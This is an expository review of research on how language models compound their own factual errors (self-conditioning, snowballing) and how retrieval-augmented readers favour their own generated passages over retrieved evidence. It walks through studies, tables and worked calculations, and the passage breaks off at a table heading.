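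In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and checked every fact against Wikipedia and then Google. They found support for 94.5% of the facts in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500 words. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These rates are high, but a biography contains so many facts that several can still be unsupported. In one experiment, the text after the first sentence contained about 60 facts on average, and roughly 9% had no support, or five or six per biography.

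Longer texts seem to have been less accurate mainly because the model runs out of things it knows well. GPT-4o scored 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when it wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life than when it wrote 400 words on only one part. In a 100-word text on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, it said he became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh in 2010. In a 200-word text, it wrongly added that he rose to the post in 2009.

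Open models do worse. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested 11 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, and used Claude with web search to check most of the claims. For the largest, Qwen3-32B, 65% of claims in biographies were supported, as were 75% on a broader set of topics. On subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, no model exceeded 42%, although half of those subjects had no Wikipedia page. The two studies used different subjects and checkers, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and neither covers the strongest models of 2026.

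### From a guess to a premise

Suppose the model has written "The Ostrel Valley Railway built its locomotives in the town of" and gives Marlby a probability of 0.4, Corrand 0.3 and other towns the rest. The software picks Marlby. Only the word is added to the text, without its probability, so "Marlby" looks the same as it would if its probability had been 0.99.

The model now has to continue a text that places the works at Marlby. In its training data, people who wrote sentences like that usually knew about the works and often went on to give details. The model is therefore likely to continue with several hundred employees at Marlby and unlikely to mention the wool sheds at Corrand. Researchers call this effect of a model's earlier output on its later output self-conditioning, or snowballing when it leads to further false statements.

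Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, describe the effect in terms of associations. The strength of the association between some words *s* in the context and some words *o* in the output is

*Ψ*(*o*, *s*) = log [ *P*(*o* | *s*) / *P*(*o*) ],

which is positive if *s* makes *o* more likely than usual. In one example, the open model Olmo-7B had to name a singer, and the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" made it more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for that film. The sentence says nothing that points to Elton John, but the words have a strong association with him. If the associations are independent, their strengths simply add up, so every further sentence about the Marlby works makes Marlby more likely to appear again. Sun and colleagues offer this as an intuitive picture, and real associations are unlikely to be fully independent.

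Self-conditioning can make a model contradict facts it would get right if asked separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the correct answer was always no. Those in the third listed 12 flights between lettered cities and asked whether there was a route from one particular city to another, and the correct answer was again always no.

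ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered "Yes" or "No" before any reasoning more than 95% of the time. When the answer was wrong, they then justified it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime and gave the false factorization 13 × 745. The researchers then took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation, for example whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. The table shows how often the models answered the original question wrongly and how often they then rejected their own claim.

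| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong | ChatGPT: rejected own claim | GPT-4: wrong | GPT-4: rejected own claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

The study's best-known result is that, on average, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These averages may be somewhat too high, because the answer that exposed a mistake was always "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would seem better at spotting its errors than it is. That tendency can't easily explain the flight results, though, because both models had usually said "yes" to the original question and then rejected a flight that wasn't on the list they were given.

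Asking the models to think step by step reduced the average error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. The models could again recognise most of the remaining errors separately. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, and then made up a third to match.

Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model can't solve in the single step before it says "yes" or "no", so the first mistake came from answering too early. When a model writes background text about an obscure railway, it first goes wrong because it lacks knowledge, and it may have no better information that contradicts the mistake. But the model also tends to commit to a claim early in such a passage, often in the first sentence, as in the one about the Marlby works.

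### How much one error adds to the next

In a test on ordinary factual prose, Zhao and colleagues found little sign that a false first sentence snowballs into more errors. They changed a fact in the first sentence of each test biography, such as a date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The accuracy of the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%. Accuracy over all the later sentences rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

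They also measured whether errors cluster in unaltered biographies. The correlation between one fact being false and the next being false was about 0.1, and close to zero for facts further apart. They conclude that errors spread only weakly and briefly. But a wrong birthday is easy to contain, since little else in a biography depends on it. If the passage puts the locomotive works in the wrong town, any later sentence about the size or history of the works must also be wrong.

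Chakrabarti found more clustering in four Qwen3 models. He compared how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one. To limit the effect of difficult topics, the table covers only responses that contained both true and false claims.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
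| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio of the risk of a false claim after another false claim to the risk after a true one rises with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71. Chakrabarti concludes that fabrications snowball faster in bigger models, which is true in relative terms. In absolute terms, a false claim adds about 20 percentage points to the risk in each of the three larger models, and the ratio grows because the risk after a true claim shrinks. The largest of the four models is also the least likely to follow one false claim with another. A bigger model is therefore still the better choice for writing background passages, though a false claim in its text is a stronger warning about the next claim.

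The difference in the last column measures roughly the same thing as Zhao and colleagues' correlation, so the 0.21 for Qwen3-8B can be compared with about 0.1 for GPT-4o. Part of the gap may come from the method, because Zhao and colleagues measured each error against the average for its own biography, which removes more of the influence of difficult subjects than Chakrabarti's selection does.

Neither figure proves that one error causes the next. A passage can also move from things the model knows to things it doesn't, which would produce several false claims in a row even if none influenced the others. This could also explain much of the decline in accuracy that Chakrabarti found within responses. On the broader set of topics, Qwen3-32B's rate of false claims rose from 11% at the start of a response to about 28% at the end.

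### Bias, risk and a stronger model as a guide

To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one, token by token. For every candidate token, he calculated

*δ* = log *p*(model) − log *p*(stronger model),

which is positive if the model rates the token too highly by the stronger model's standard. Weighting each token by the model's own probability gives *δ* an average and a variance. The average square of *δ* then splits exactly into two parts:

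average of *δ*² = (average of *δ*)² + variance of *δ*.

He calls the first part bias and the second part risk. Suppose the model gives Marlby and Corrand a probability of 0.5 each, and the stronger model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. With logarithms to base 2, *δ* is 1 for Marlby and about −0.58 for Corrand. The average is 0.21, so the bias is only 0.04, but the risk is 0.63. The two models nearly agree on average, but *δ* varies greatly with which town the software picks. If it picks Marlby, the text now contains a word to which the stronger model gave half the probability that the first model did, and both models have to continue from there.

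A model can calculate its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the next token, from its own probabilities, but it can't calculate risk, which depends on the stronger model's probabilities. Entropy and risk both jumped at the first false claim in a response. In the Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, entropy lost half of its jump in less than one token, while risk (measured as a standard deviation) took three to five tokens. So the model looks confident again, judging by its probabilities, soon after it has guessed. A detector that looks for disagreement between several answers from the same model gave a warning about 30% weaker for follow-up fabrications than for the first one.

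Chakrabarti then intervened while the models were writing. The stronger model ran alongside the weaker one, and wherever it gave a high probability to a token that the weaker model underrated, the system adjusted the weaker model's probabilities for two tokens. The adjustment reduced the variance of *δ* while keeping its average the same. In six models from three families, this removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the response. For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims fell from 35% to 13%. Adjustments meant to increase the variance didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that variance matters and that the benefit didn't come merely from disturbing the text.

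This is good evidence that many false claims depend on a few unlucky choices of token. It is weaker evidence for snowballing, because the system intervened 15 to 48 times per response and so could also prevent new errors unrelated to earlier ones. A second experiment tested snowballing more directly by making the adjustment only between one false claim and the next. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. But Chakrabarti selected cases where the second claim was false, and some of those claims would have come out true on a fresh attempt even without the adjustment, so the true effect is probably smaller.

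The numbers are also limited as practical estimates. Chakrabarti chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results, and some models had only about 20 test responses. The method needs a stronger model at every step, and anyone who has one could use it to write the passage instead. The analysis treats the stronger model as the standard, although it can be wrong too. All the models ran with reasoning mode turned off, and the ratios from 1.08 to 1.71 come from a single family of models with at most 8 billion parameters each.

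### Mistaking an action for an observation

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation for self-conditioning that applies to any system trained to predict what others do. Its example is a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that watches many such games without knowing what the expert knows learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

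Now the model has to play. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice in the same way as an expert's choice, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is

*P*(prize in 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that an expert would choose box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or in box 2. But the model isn't an expert, and its choice had nothing to do with the prize. The correct calculation leaves those factors out:

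*P*(prize in 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = ½.

In the theory of causation, the notation "do" marks something the reasoner brought about rather than observed. Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when the model mistakes its own action for evidence about the world.

The same calculation works for the railway. Suppose Marlby and Corrand are equally likely at first, and people who write about railways name the right town 90% of the time. A reader who sees "Marlby" in such a person's text should give it a probability of 0.9. If a model wrote "Marlby" by picking at random, the probability should stay at 0.5. A model that has only learned to continue other people's text will continue as if the probability were 0.9 in both cases. This is the same double counting as in the earlier two-passage calculation, but within a single passage.

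A simulation by Ortega and colleagues shows how hard it can be for a model to recover from its own wrong choices. The model repeatedly chooses one of five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model has learned from experts who choose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If it treats its own choices as an expert's, choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by six. A loss should then reduce those odds, but only by a factor of three, so even a losing turn doubles the odds in favour of the machine just played. In two of the three runs that the researchers printed, the model settled on a wrong machine. When they used the correct calculation, it found the best machine in all three.

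On this account, a model goes wrong because it treats its own words as if a knowledgeable person had written them, even if it has no preference for its own writing. The error should be small when the rest of the context clearly reveals the hidden fact, because the two calculations then give nearly the same result. A document that plainly places the works at Corrand, for example, ought to correct most of the error. But the account describes an ideal predictor of human text, and developers train today's assistants further. Ortega and colleagues show that training can in principle remove the delusion, if the model acts and then learns what an expert would have done in its place.

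### Do reasoning models escape?

Some newer models resist their own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words paired with numbers, then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't lower the score just by staying in the total.

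Without reasoning, models made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were still almost perfect at the hundredth turn after a correct history, became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Asking models to check their own answers helped only partly. With reasoning switched on, however, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at the hundredth turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

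These models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers at all, so they seem to have worked out each turn afresh rather than noticed the errors and corrected them. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training by reward may have made the models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, and the system also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which left less old text to influence the new answer. The second reason fits their finding that removing the earlier history also reduced the problem in models without reasoning.

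There is less direct evidence that models revise their own text. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit and correct a mistake in a small number of cases. In the silent recoveries reported in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, models got the right answer without mentioning the planted error, which again looks more like working around a mistake than revising it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites the Qwen3 result alongside a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation don't recover.

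A running total is also much easier to correct than a background passage. The list of numbers stays in the context, so a model that ignores its old answers can always find the right one. To recheck its sentence about Marlby, a model has only its weights to draw on. If they contain the right town, reasoning may bring it out, just as GPT-4 rejected its own false claims when asked about them separately. If they don't, a fresh attempt will produce another guess.

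## What readers do when a generated and a retrieved passage disagree

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* is the main study of real conflicts like the one between the two railway passages. Tan and colleagues collected thousands of questions on which a model's own passage and a Wikipedia passage led to different answers, only one of them correct. When they showed the model both passages, it usually gave the answer from its own, but whether that was a mistake is less clear than the best-known scores suggest.

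### Building the conflict sets

The team started with 12,367 questions from Natural Questions and 20,150 from TriviaQA. For each question, Contriever retrieved its top-ranked Wikipedia passage, and a language model wrote a background passage with the generate-then-read prompt.

Without a length limit, the models often wrote more than 250 words, over twice the length of a retrieved passage. Since a reader might favor a longer passage just because it is longer, the team also specified a length of about *n* words in the prompt. GPT-4 kept to this length well. The other models didn't, so the team tried several values of *n* and kept the one that brought their passages closest in length to the retrieved ones. The average lengths then differed by less than 3%.

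The reader next answered every question twice, once from each passage alone. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one of the two answers was correct under exact match. The first condition makes it likely, though not certain, that the reader took each answer from the passage.

In one of their printed examples, the question is what the Allies in the First World War called the defence line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. According to the retrieved passage, the British called it the Hindenburg Line and the other Allies adopted the name, which is correct. The generated passage gives the name as the Westwall and dates the line's construction by Germany to between 1936 and 1940, long after that war had ended.

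The remaining questions fall into two sets for each reader. In the retrieved-right set, only the retrieved passage leads to the correct answer, and in the generated-right set, only the generated passage does. With GPT-4 as both generator and reader, Natural Questions yielded 763 retrieved-right and 1,120 generated-right questions, together about 15% of the total. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, had more conflicts, with 1,381 and 1,423 questions in the two sets, or about 23%.

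In the main test, the reader got the question with both passages, in random order.

### A score for which passage wins

To find out which passage the reader followed, Tan and colleagues compared its answer with the two it had given earlier from single passages. Let *ρ*(gen) be the share of questions on which it repeats the answer from the generated passage, and *ρ*(ret) the share on which it repeats the answer from the retrieved one. Their measure is

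DiffGR = (*ρ*(gen) − *ρ*(ret)) / (*ρ*(gen) + *ρ*(ret)).

DiffGR is 1 for a reader that always follows generated passages, −1 for one that always follows retrieved passages, and 0 for one that follows both equally often. On the retrieved-right questions where GPT-3.5's closed-book answer matched neither passage, GPT-3.5 repeated the generated answer 67.83% of the time and the retrieved answer 12.91% of the time. Dividing the difference (54.92) by the sum (80.74) gives a DiffGR of 0.68. For the whole retrieved-right set, DiffGR is 0.66.

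Dividing 1 + DiffGR by 1 − DiffGR gives the number of times the reader followed the generated passage for each time it followed the retrieved one. For a DiffGR of 0.68, this is 1.68 / 0.32, or a little over five.

DiffGR leaves out answers that match neither passage. A reader that followed the generated passage 6% of the time and the retrieved one 1% of the time would score higher than GPT-3.5 did, even though most of its answers would match neither. The omitted answers are a minority in these experiments, but they matter for the weakest reader.

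### The main result

The table shows the results on Natural Questions when each model read its own passages. All figures are percentages.

| Reader | Correct when only the retrieved passage is right | Of these questions: followed generated | Followed retrieved | Followed neither | Correct when only the generated passage is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.69 | 73.8 | 17.4 | 8.8 | 91.34 |
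| GPT-3.5 | 14.94 | 70.8 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 91.85 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.64 | 72.2 | 18.1 | 9.7 | 90.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.51 | 61.5 | 20.7 | 17.8 | 70.77 |

On the questions where the retrieved passage was the correct one, every reader had answered all of them correctly when given that passage alone. When GPT-4 was also given the passage it had generated, it got fewer than one in five of these questions right. When the generated passage was the correct one, the retrieved passage hardly ever misled GPT-4.

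Results on TriviaQA were similar. The four readers scored between 18.5% and 22.2% when only the retrieved passage was right and between 81.2% and 94.6% when only the generated one was. These results also help rule out flawed scoring as the explanation. Some generated answers marked wrong may have been right but phrased in a way the list of accepted answers didn't include. TriviaQA has longer lists, so this should happen less often there, but the readers did only slightly better on it.

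### Other search systems and other orders

Tan and colleagues tested whether the reader favoured its own passages because Contriever often returns poor ones. They built new retrieved-right sets with passages from BM25, a word-matching search method, and with passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. DiffGR was 0.507 with BM25, 0.502 with Contriever and 0.466 with the human-labelled passages. Better passages reduced the preference only slightly; even with the human-labelled ones, the reader followed its own false passage nearly three times as often as the true one. But the test used only Llama 2 7B as the reader, and the stronger models might have followed good passages more often.

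The order of the passages also made little difference on Natural Questions. With GPT-3.5 as generator and reader, DiffGR was 0.699 when the generated passage came first and 0.665 when the retrieved one did. The gap was larger on TriviaQA, at 0.682 against 0.556. Putting the retrieved passage first lowered the preference for the generated one from about 5.3 to one to 3.5 to one, a useful reduction but far too small to reverse it. The team did not repeat this test with the other three models.

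Later experiments in the study link the preference to how closely a passage resembles the question and how complete it is.

### Is following the generated passage a mistake?

GPT-4's score of 17.69% comes from questions that the researchers selected because the generated passage was wrong. A reader that trusts generated passages would score badly on these questions even if such passages were usually right. Because the reader is given two conflicting passages with no sign of which one is wrong, a fair test of its choices also has to include questions where the generated passage was right, with both sets in their actual proportions.

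GPT-4 had 1,883 conflicts on Natural Questions. The generated passage supported the right answer in 1,120 of them and the retrieved passage in the other 763, so a reader that always followed the generated passage would be right on 59.5%, and one that always followed the retrieved passage would be right on 40.5%. GPT-4 was right on 91.34% of the first group and 17.69% of the second, which is about 1,023 + 135 = 1,158 questions, or 61.5% of all the conflicts.

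The table gives the same calculation for all four readers, as percentages of their conflicts.

| Reader | Natural Questions: always generated | Always retrieved | Actual reader | TriviaQA: always generated | Always retrieved | Actual reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.5 | 40.5 | 61.5 | 71.5 | 28.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9 | 39.1 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 30.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.9 | 48.1 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 41.2 | 62.5 |
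| Llama 2 7B | 50.7 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 54.1 | 45.9 | 54.1 |

The two fixed rules also describe real systems. Because of how the team built the sets, a reader given only the retrieved passage gets exactly the "always retrieved" score on these questions. Adding a generated passage therefore raised GPT-4's accuracy on its Natural Questions conflicts from 40.5% to 61.5%, though it also made hundreds of correct answers wrong.

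Preferring its own passages was therefore sensible for GPT-4. The retrieved passage deserved more trust in the invented railway calculation, but it was right in only 40.5% of GPT-4's real conflicts. A reader with no other way to choose would do best to follow the generated passage every time. It would score 0% on the retrieved-right set and have a DiffGR of 1, which looks like the worst possible bias, but it would still do better overall than if it always followed the retrieved passage. Tan and colleagues describe −1 as the ideal DiffGR on the retrieved-right set, but only a reader that can always tell which passage is right could reach that score without failing on the generated-right set.

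GPT-4 had some ability to tell which passage was right. It followed the retrieved passage on 17.4% of the questions where that passage was right and on 5.9% of those where it was wrong. But this helped very little. Compared with always following the generated passage, GPT-4 gained about 135 correct answers and lost 97, a net gain of about 38. On all 1,883 questions, it had already extracted the correct answer from one of the two passages, yet it missed nearly four in ten. Nobody tested people on the same pairs, so it is unclear how many of the missed questions a careful reader could have got right. Some were surely answerable, since a line built in the 1930s can't have had a name in the First World War.

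Llama 2 7B did worse on Natural Questions than either fixed rule, mainly because about 18% of its answers matched neither passage. When its answer did match one of them, it had picked the right passage about 56% of the time. Its preference for generated passages mattered less, because the two kinds of passage were right almost equally often and favouring either one would have lost it almost no points. The conflict between passages seems to have confused this model as much as it biased it.

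Stronger evidence against the readers comes from mixed pairs, in which one model reads another's passages. When GPT-4 read passages by Llama 2 7B, the generated passage was right in only 600 conflicts on Natural Questions and the retrieved one in 1,627. A sensible bettor would now switch sides. Tan and colleagues print GPT-4's choices for the part of these sets where its closed-book answer differed from both passages' answers:

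| Passages GPT-4 read | Share of conflicts in which the generated passage was right | How often GPT-4 followed the generated passage when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 43% | 66.1% |
| Llama 2 7B's | 19% | 62.2% |

The generated passages became less than half as reliable, but GPT-4 followed the false ones almost as often as before. On questions where Llama 2 7B's passage conflicted with the retrieved one, a reader that always followed the retrieved passage would have scored 81%. GPT-4 scored at most about 40%, even assuming it correctly answered every question where the generated passage was right.

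The prompt didn't state who wrote the passages, so GPT-4 could judge their reliability only from the text. It favoured generated passages whether or not this was justified. Not knowing the authors is a partial excuse, but it also means that favouring its own passages was a good choice partly by luck. The word "irrational" therefore fits this disregard for reliability better than the preference itself.

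### An experiment with the opposite result

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Chen, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B a true passage written by a human and a false one written by the model itself. The models usually followed the human passage. The table shows how often they did so on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search queries.

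| Reader | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 81.4% | 67.3% |

GPT-3.5 chose the true passage on about 70% of Natural Questions in Chen and colleagues' experiment and on about 15% in Tan and colleagues', very probably because the two teams made the false passages differently. Chen and colleagues asked the model to paraphrase the human passage and then replaced the correct answer with a false one that fitted the grammar, so the two passages had nearly the same content and answered the question about equally directly. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, each false answer was an error the generator had made itself while trying to answer the question, and a reader from the same model is likely to find such an error plausible.

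The questions also differed, because Chen and colleagues didn't select ones on which the model's own passage had failed. Their sample therefore includes many questions that the model could answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered 44% of their Natural Questions correctly in all five closed-book attempts. But memory doesn't fully explain why the models followed true passages. On questions that it got wrong all five times, GPT-3.5 still followed the true passage in 58.6% of the pairs with one true and one false passage, and Llama 2 70B did so in 75.4%.

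In an extra test with 100 passages, the team had the models write passages directly from the question and its correct answer, which is closer to generate-then-read. GPT-3.5 now preferred these passages in 86% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, while Llama 2 70B preferred them in only 38% and 57%. Because both passages contained the same answer, the team had to ask each model which one it had used, and the model's report may not reflect what determined its answer.

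The two studies are compatible. A model that reads its own false text doesn't automatically follow it, but it seems much more likely to do so when it wrote that text to answer the question.

### Newer models

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* appeared in August 2024 and tested four models, all from 2023. No one appears to have published a full replication with a model released in 2025 or 2026, and the newer evidence covers only parts of the experiment.

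In the closest replication, *Align Documents to Questions*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave two open models from 2024 a correct retrieved passage and an incorrect generated one. Llama 3 8B answered 19.4% of the Natural Questions and 17.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 16.1% and 14.2%. These scores are no better than those of the Llama 2 models, so a year of progress in small models did not remove the problem. When the team rewrote the retrieved passages in the style of generated ones, the scores rose to between 65.8% and 77.4%, which shows that the models could use the evidence.

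Li and colleagues report results only for cases where the retrieved passage is right. Without results for cases where the generated passage is right, nobody can calculate how the two models would compare with a fixed rule. The team also tested a more recent model, GPT-5 mini, but only with ordinary retrieved passages, not with conflicting ones.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer readers on a different kind of conflict. The readers were six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 families. Each question came with a true statement and a false one, which were identical except for the answer. For example, a question might ask for a state's minimum wage on a certain date, and the two statements would give different amounts. The model chose among five options, including that it had insufficient information. The team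 counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without any text.

When given only the false statement, the models switched to the false answer on 75.4% of these questions. When given both statements, they chose the false answer on 21.0% and the correct one on 77.1%, and almost never chose the option for insufficient information. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of false answers rose from 14.7% in the smallest model to 27.5% in the largest.

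These readers did far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but their test was much easier because their own knowledge supported the true statement. The 21% result is less reassuring than it looks, because a reader's own knowledge usually supports a false passage that it wrote itself.

In this test, the models gave the false answer on 3.9% of questions when the true statement came first and on 38.1% when the false one did. Order had made much less difference for GPT-3.5. This is probably because order determines which text a model follows when the two are otherwise alike, but matters little when one is much easier to use. Both statements came after the question in the prompt, so the models may have favoured the first statement either because they read it first or because it was nearest to the question.

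Wang and colleagues also tried misleading statements that were true but about something else, such as the minimum wage in a different year. These misled the models on 29.3% of questions when shown alone, but on only 0.9% when shown next to the correct statement. The models could therefore choose correctly between two texts that only seemed to disagree, and had trouble mainly when the texts contradicted each other.

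Two other papers from 2026 are relevant to the result, but neither repeats the experiment. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, call the evidence on model-written text mixed. They had language models summarise, paraphrase or break up retrieved Wikipedia pages, and four readers showed no preference for these versions over ones made without a language model. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the text still contained the answer. But all the documents in a prompt had received the same treatment, so the readers never had to choose between a model's text and a human's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the published DiffGR values for all 16 pairs of reader and generator. The values averaged 0.60 when the reader and generator were the same model and 0.45 when they differed, but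 the data cover only the 2023 models.

The largest gap concerns reasoning models. Wang and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, and the 2023 models had none. A model that reasons at length before it answers could compare the two passages and reject the false one because a line built in the 1930s is irrelevant to a question about the First World War. It could also reason its way back to the answer its weights already favoured.

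## Properties of a passage that make a reader follow it

GPT-4 followed false passages by the much less reliable Llama 2 7B almost as often as its own. The prompt didn't name the model that wrote each passage, so something in the text must have led GPT-4 to follow the generated passages. Possible properties include how closely a passage matches the question, how complete it is and how easy the answer is to find. When there are several passages, repetition and order may matter too. Generated passages often have several of these properties at once, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one.

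### Closeness to the question

A model that writes a passage for a question tends to reuse the question's words. Jaccard similarity measures this overlap as the number of different words two texts share, divided by the number of different words in the two texts combined. The question about the Ostrel Valley Railway has 11 different words, and the first sentence of the generated passage has 18. They share eight, which makes 21 different words combined and a similarity of 8/21, or 0.38. The sentence in the retrieved passage that places the works at Corrand shares only "the" and "in" with the question, and its similarity is 2/34, or 0.06.

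Tan and colleagues found a similar gap in real conflicts when they compared each question with the closest sentence in each passage. On TriviaQA questions where only the retrieved passage was right, the average similarity was 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. The scores were 0.90 and 0.86 with BERTScore, which can recognise synonyms because it compares a language model's numerical representations of words.

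The team then calculated the gap for each question as

(*s*(gen) − *s*(ret)) / (*s*(gen) + *s*(ret)),

where *s* is a passage's similarity to the question. They sorted the questions by this gap into five groups of equal size. DiffGR, the score for how far a reader follows generated passages, generally rose from the group with the smallest gap to the group with the largest. These were all questions on which the reader's closed-book answer differed from both passages' answers, so agreement with that answer can't explain the trend.

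In one example, GPT-3.5 had to name the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. The generated passage began "Between 1959 and 1967, the capital of Pakistan was Karachi", and GPT-3.5 answered "Karachi". The retrieved passage contained the correct answer in a clause with no subject, "was first shifted temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 60s".

The trend doesn't prove that similarity causes the preference. In the example, the generated sentence matches the question more closely, but it also states the answer outright in a complete sentence. Tan and colleagues wanted to vary similarity alone but had trouble getting models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

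### Relevance against signs of credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, varied closeness directly by editing existing text. They collected web pages on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and took the most relevant passage from each page. A model received one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose an answer. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and its win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. Because the questions are contentious, the win rate measures influence rather than accuracy.

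The models tested were GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models, including Llama 2 Chat. A paragraph's readability had no clear relation to its win rate. The paragraph's similarity to the question, measured on numerical representations of both texts, correlated strongly with win rate in every model except GPT-4. Phrase overlap with the question had a weaker correlation.

The team then edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective generally left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself at the top raised the win rate substantially. That line contains no evidence about aspartame, so the experiment shows that a passage's closeness to the question can cause a model to follow it.

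Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people find important. The result for references is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Claude Instant wrote the edits and presumably invented the references it added. The prompts also left out web addresses and dates, so the models couldn't judge a paragraph by its publisher. People don't always agree on these features. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reports abandoning an attempt to have people label the characteristics of evidence because the annotators disagreed too much.

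Later experiments show that models can respond to a source's credibility when the prompt names the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a detail of a fictional person, place or organisation. They measured how naming a source for each table changed the probabilities of the two answers. Most models favoured government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

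Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested newer models on disagreements between two invented sources. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The team then swapped the two records. A model that always chose the source with the better record would change its answer every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. The table also shows how much the order of the reports affected the models' choices in a separate test.

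| Reader | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 1.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 13.8 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 8.2 points |

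All six models could almost always identify the more reliable source when asked, but some hardly took reliability into account when choosing an answer. GPT-6 Sol took it into account every time. This is encouraging for current models, but the basic prompt of a hybrid system gives no track record for either passage, so even GPT-6 Sol couldn't judge their reliability this way.

### Completeness

Retrieved passages often break off partway, while a model that writes a short passage normally finishes it. To test whether this matters, Tan and colleagues compared three kinds of generated passage of about the same length. The first was written as a short text, which the model could finish. The other two were longer texts cut to the length of a retrieved passage, one at the end of a sentence and the other wherever the limit fell. The researchers kept only questions to which all three versions were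 about equally similar. The table shows the DiffGR scores.

| Reader and question set | Finished passage | Cut at a sentence end | Cut anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
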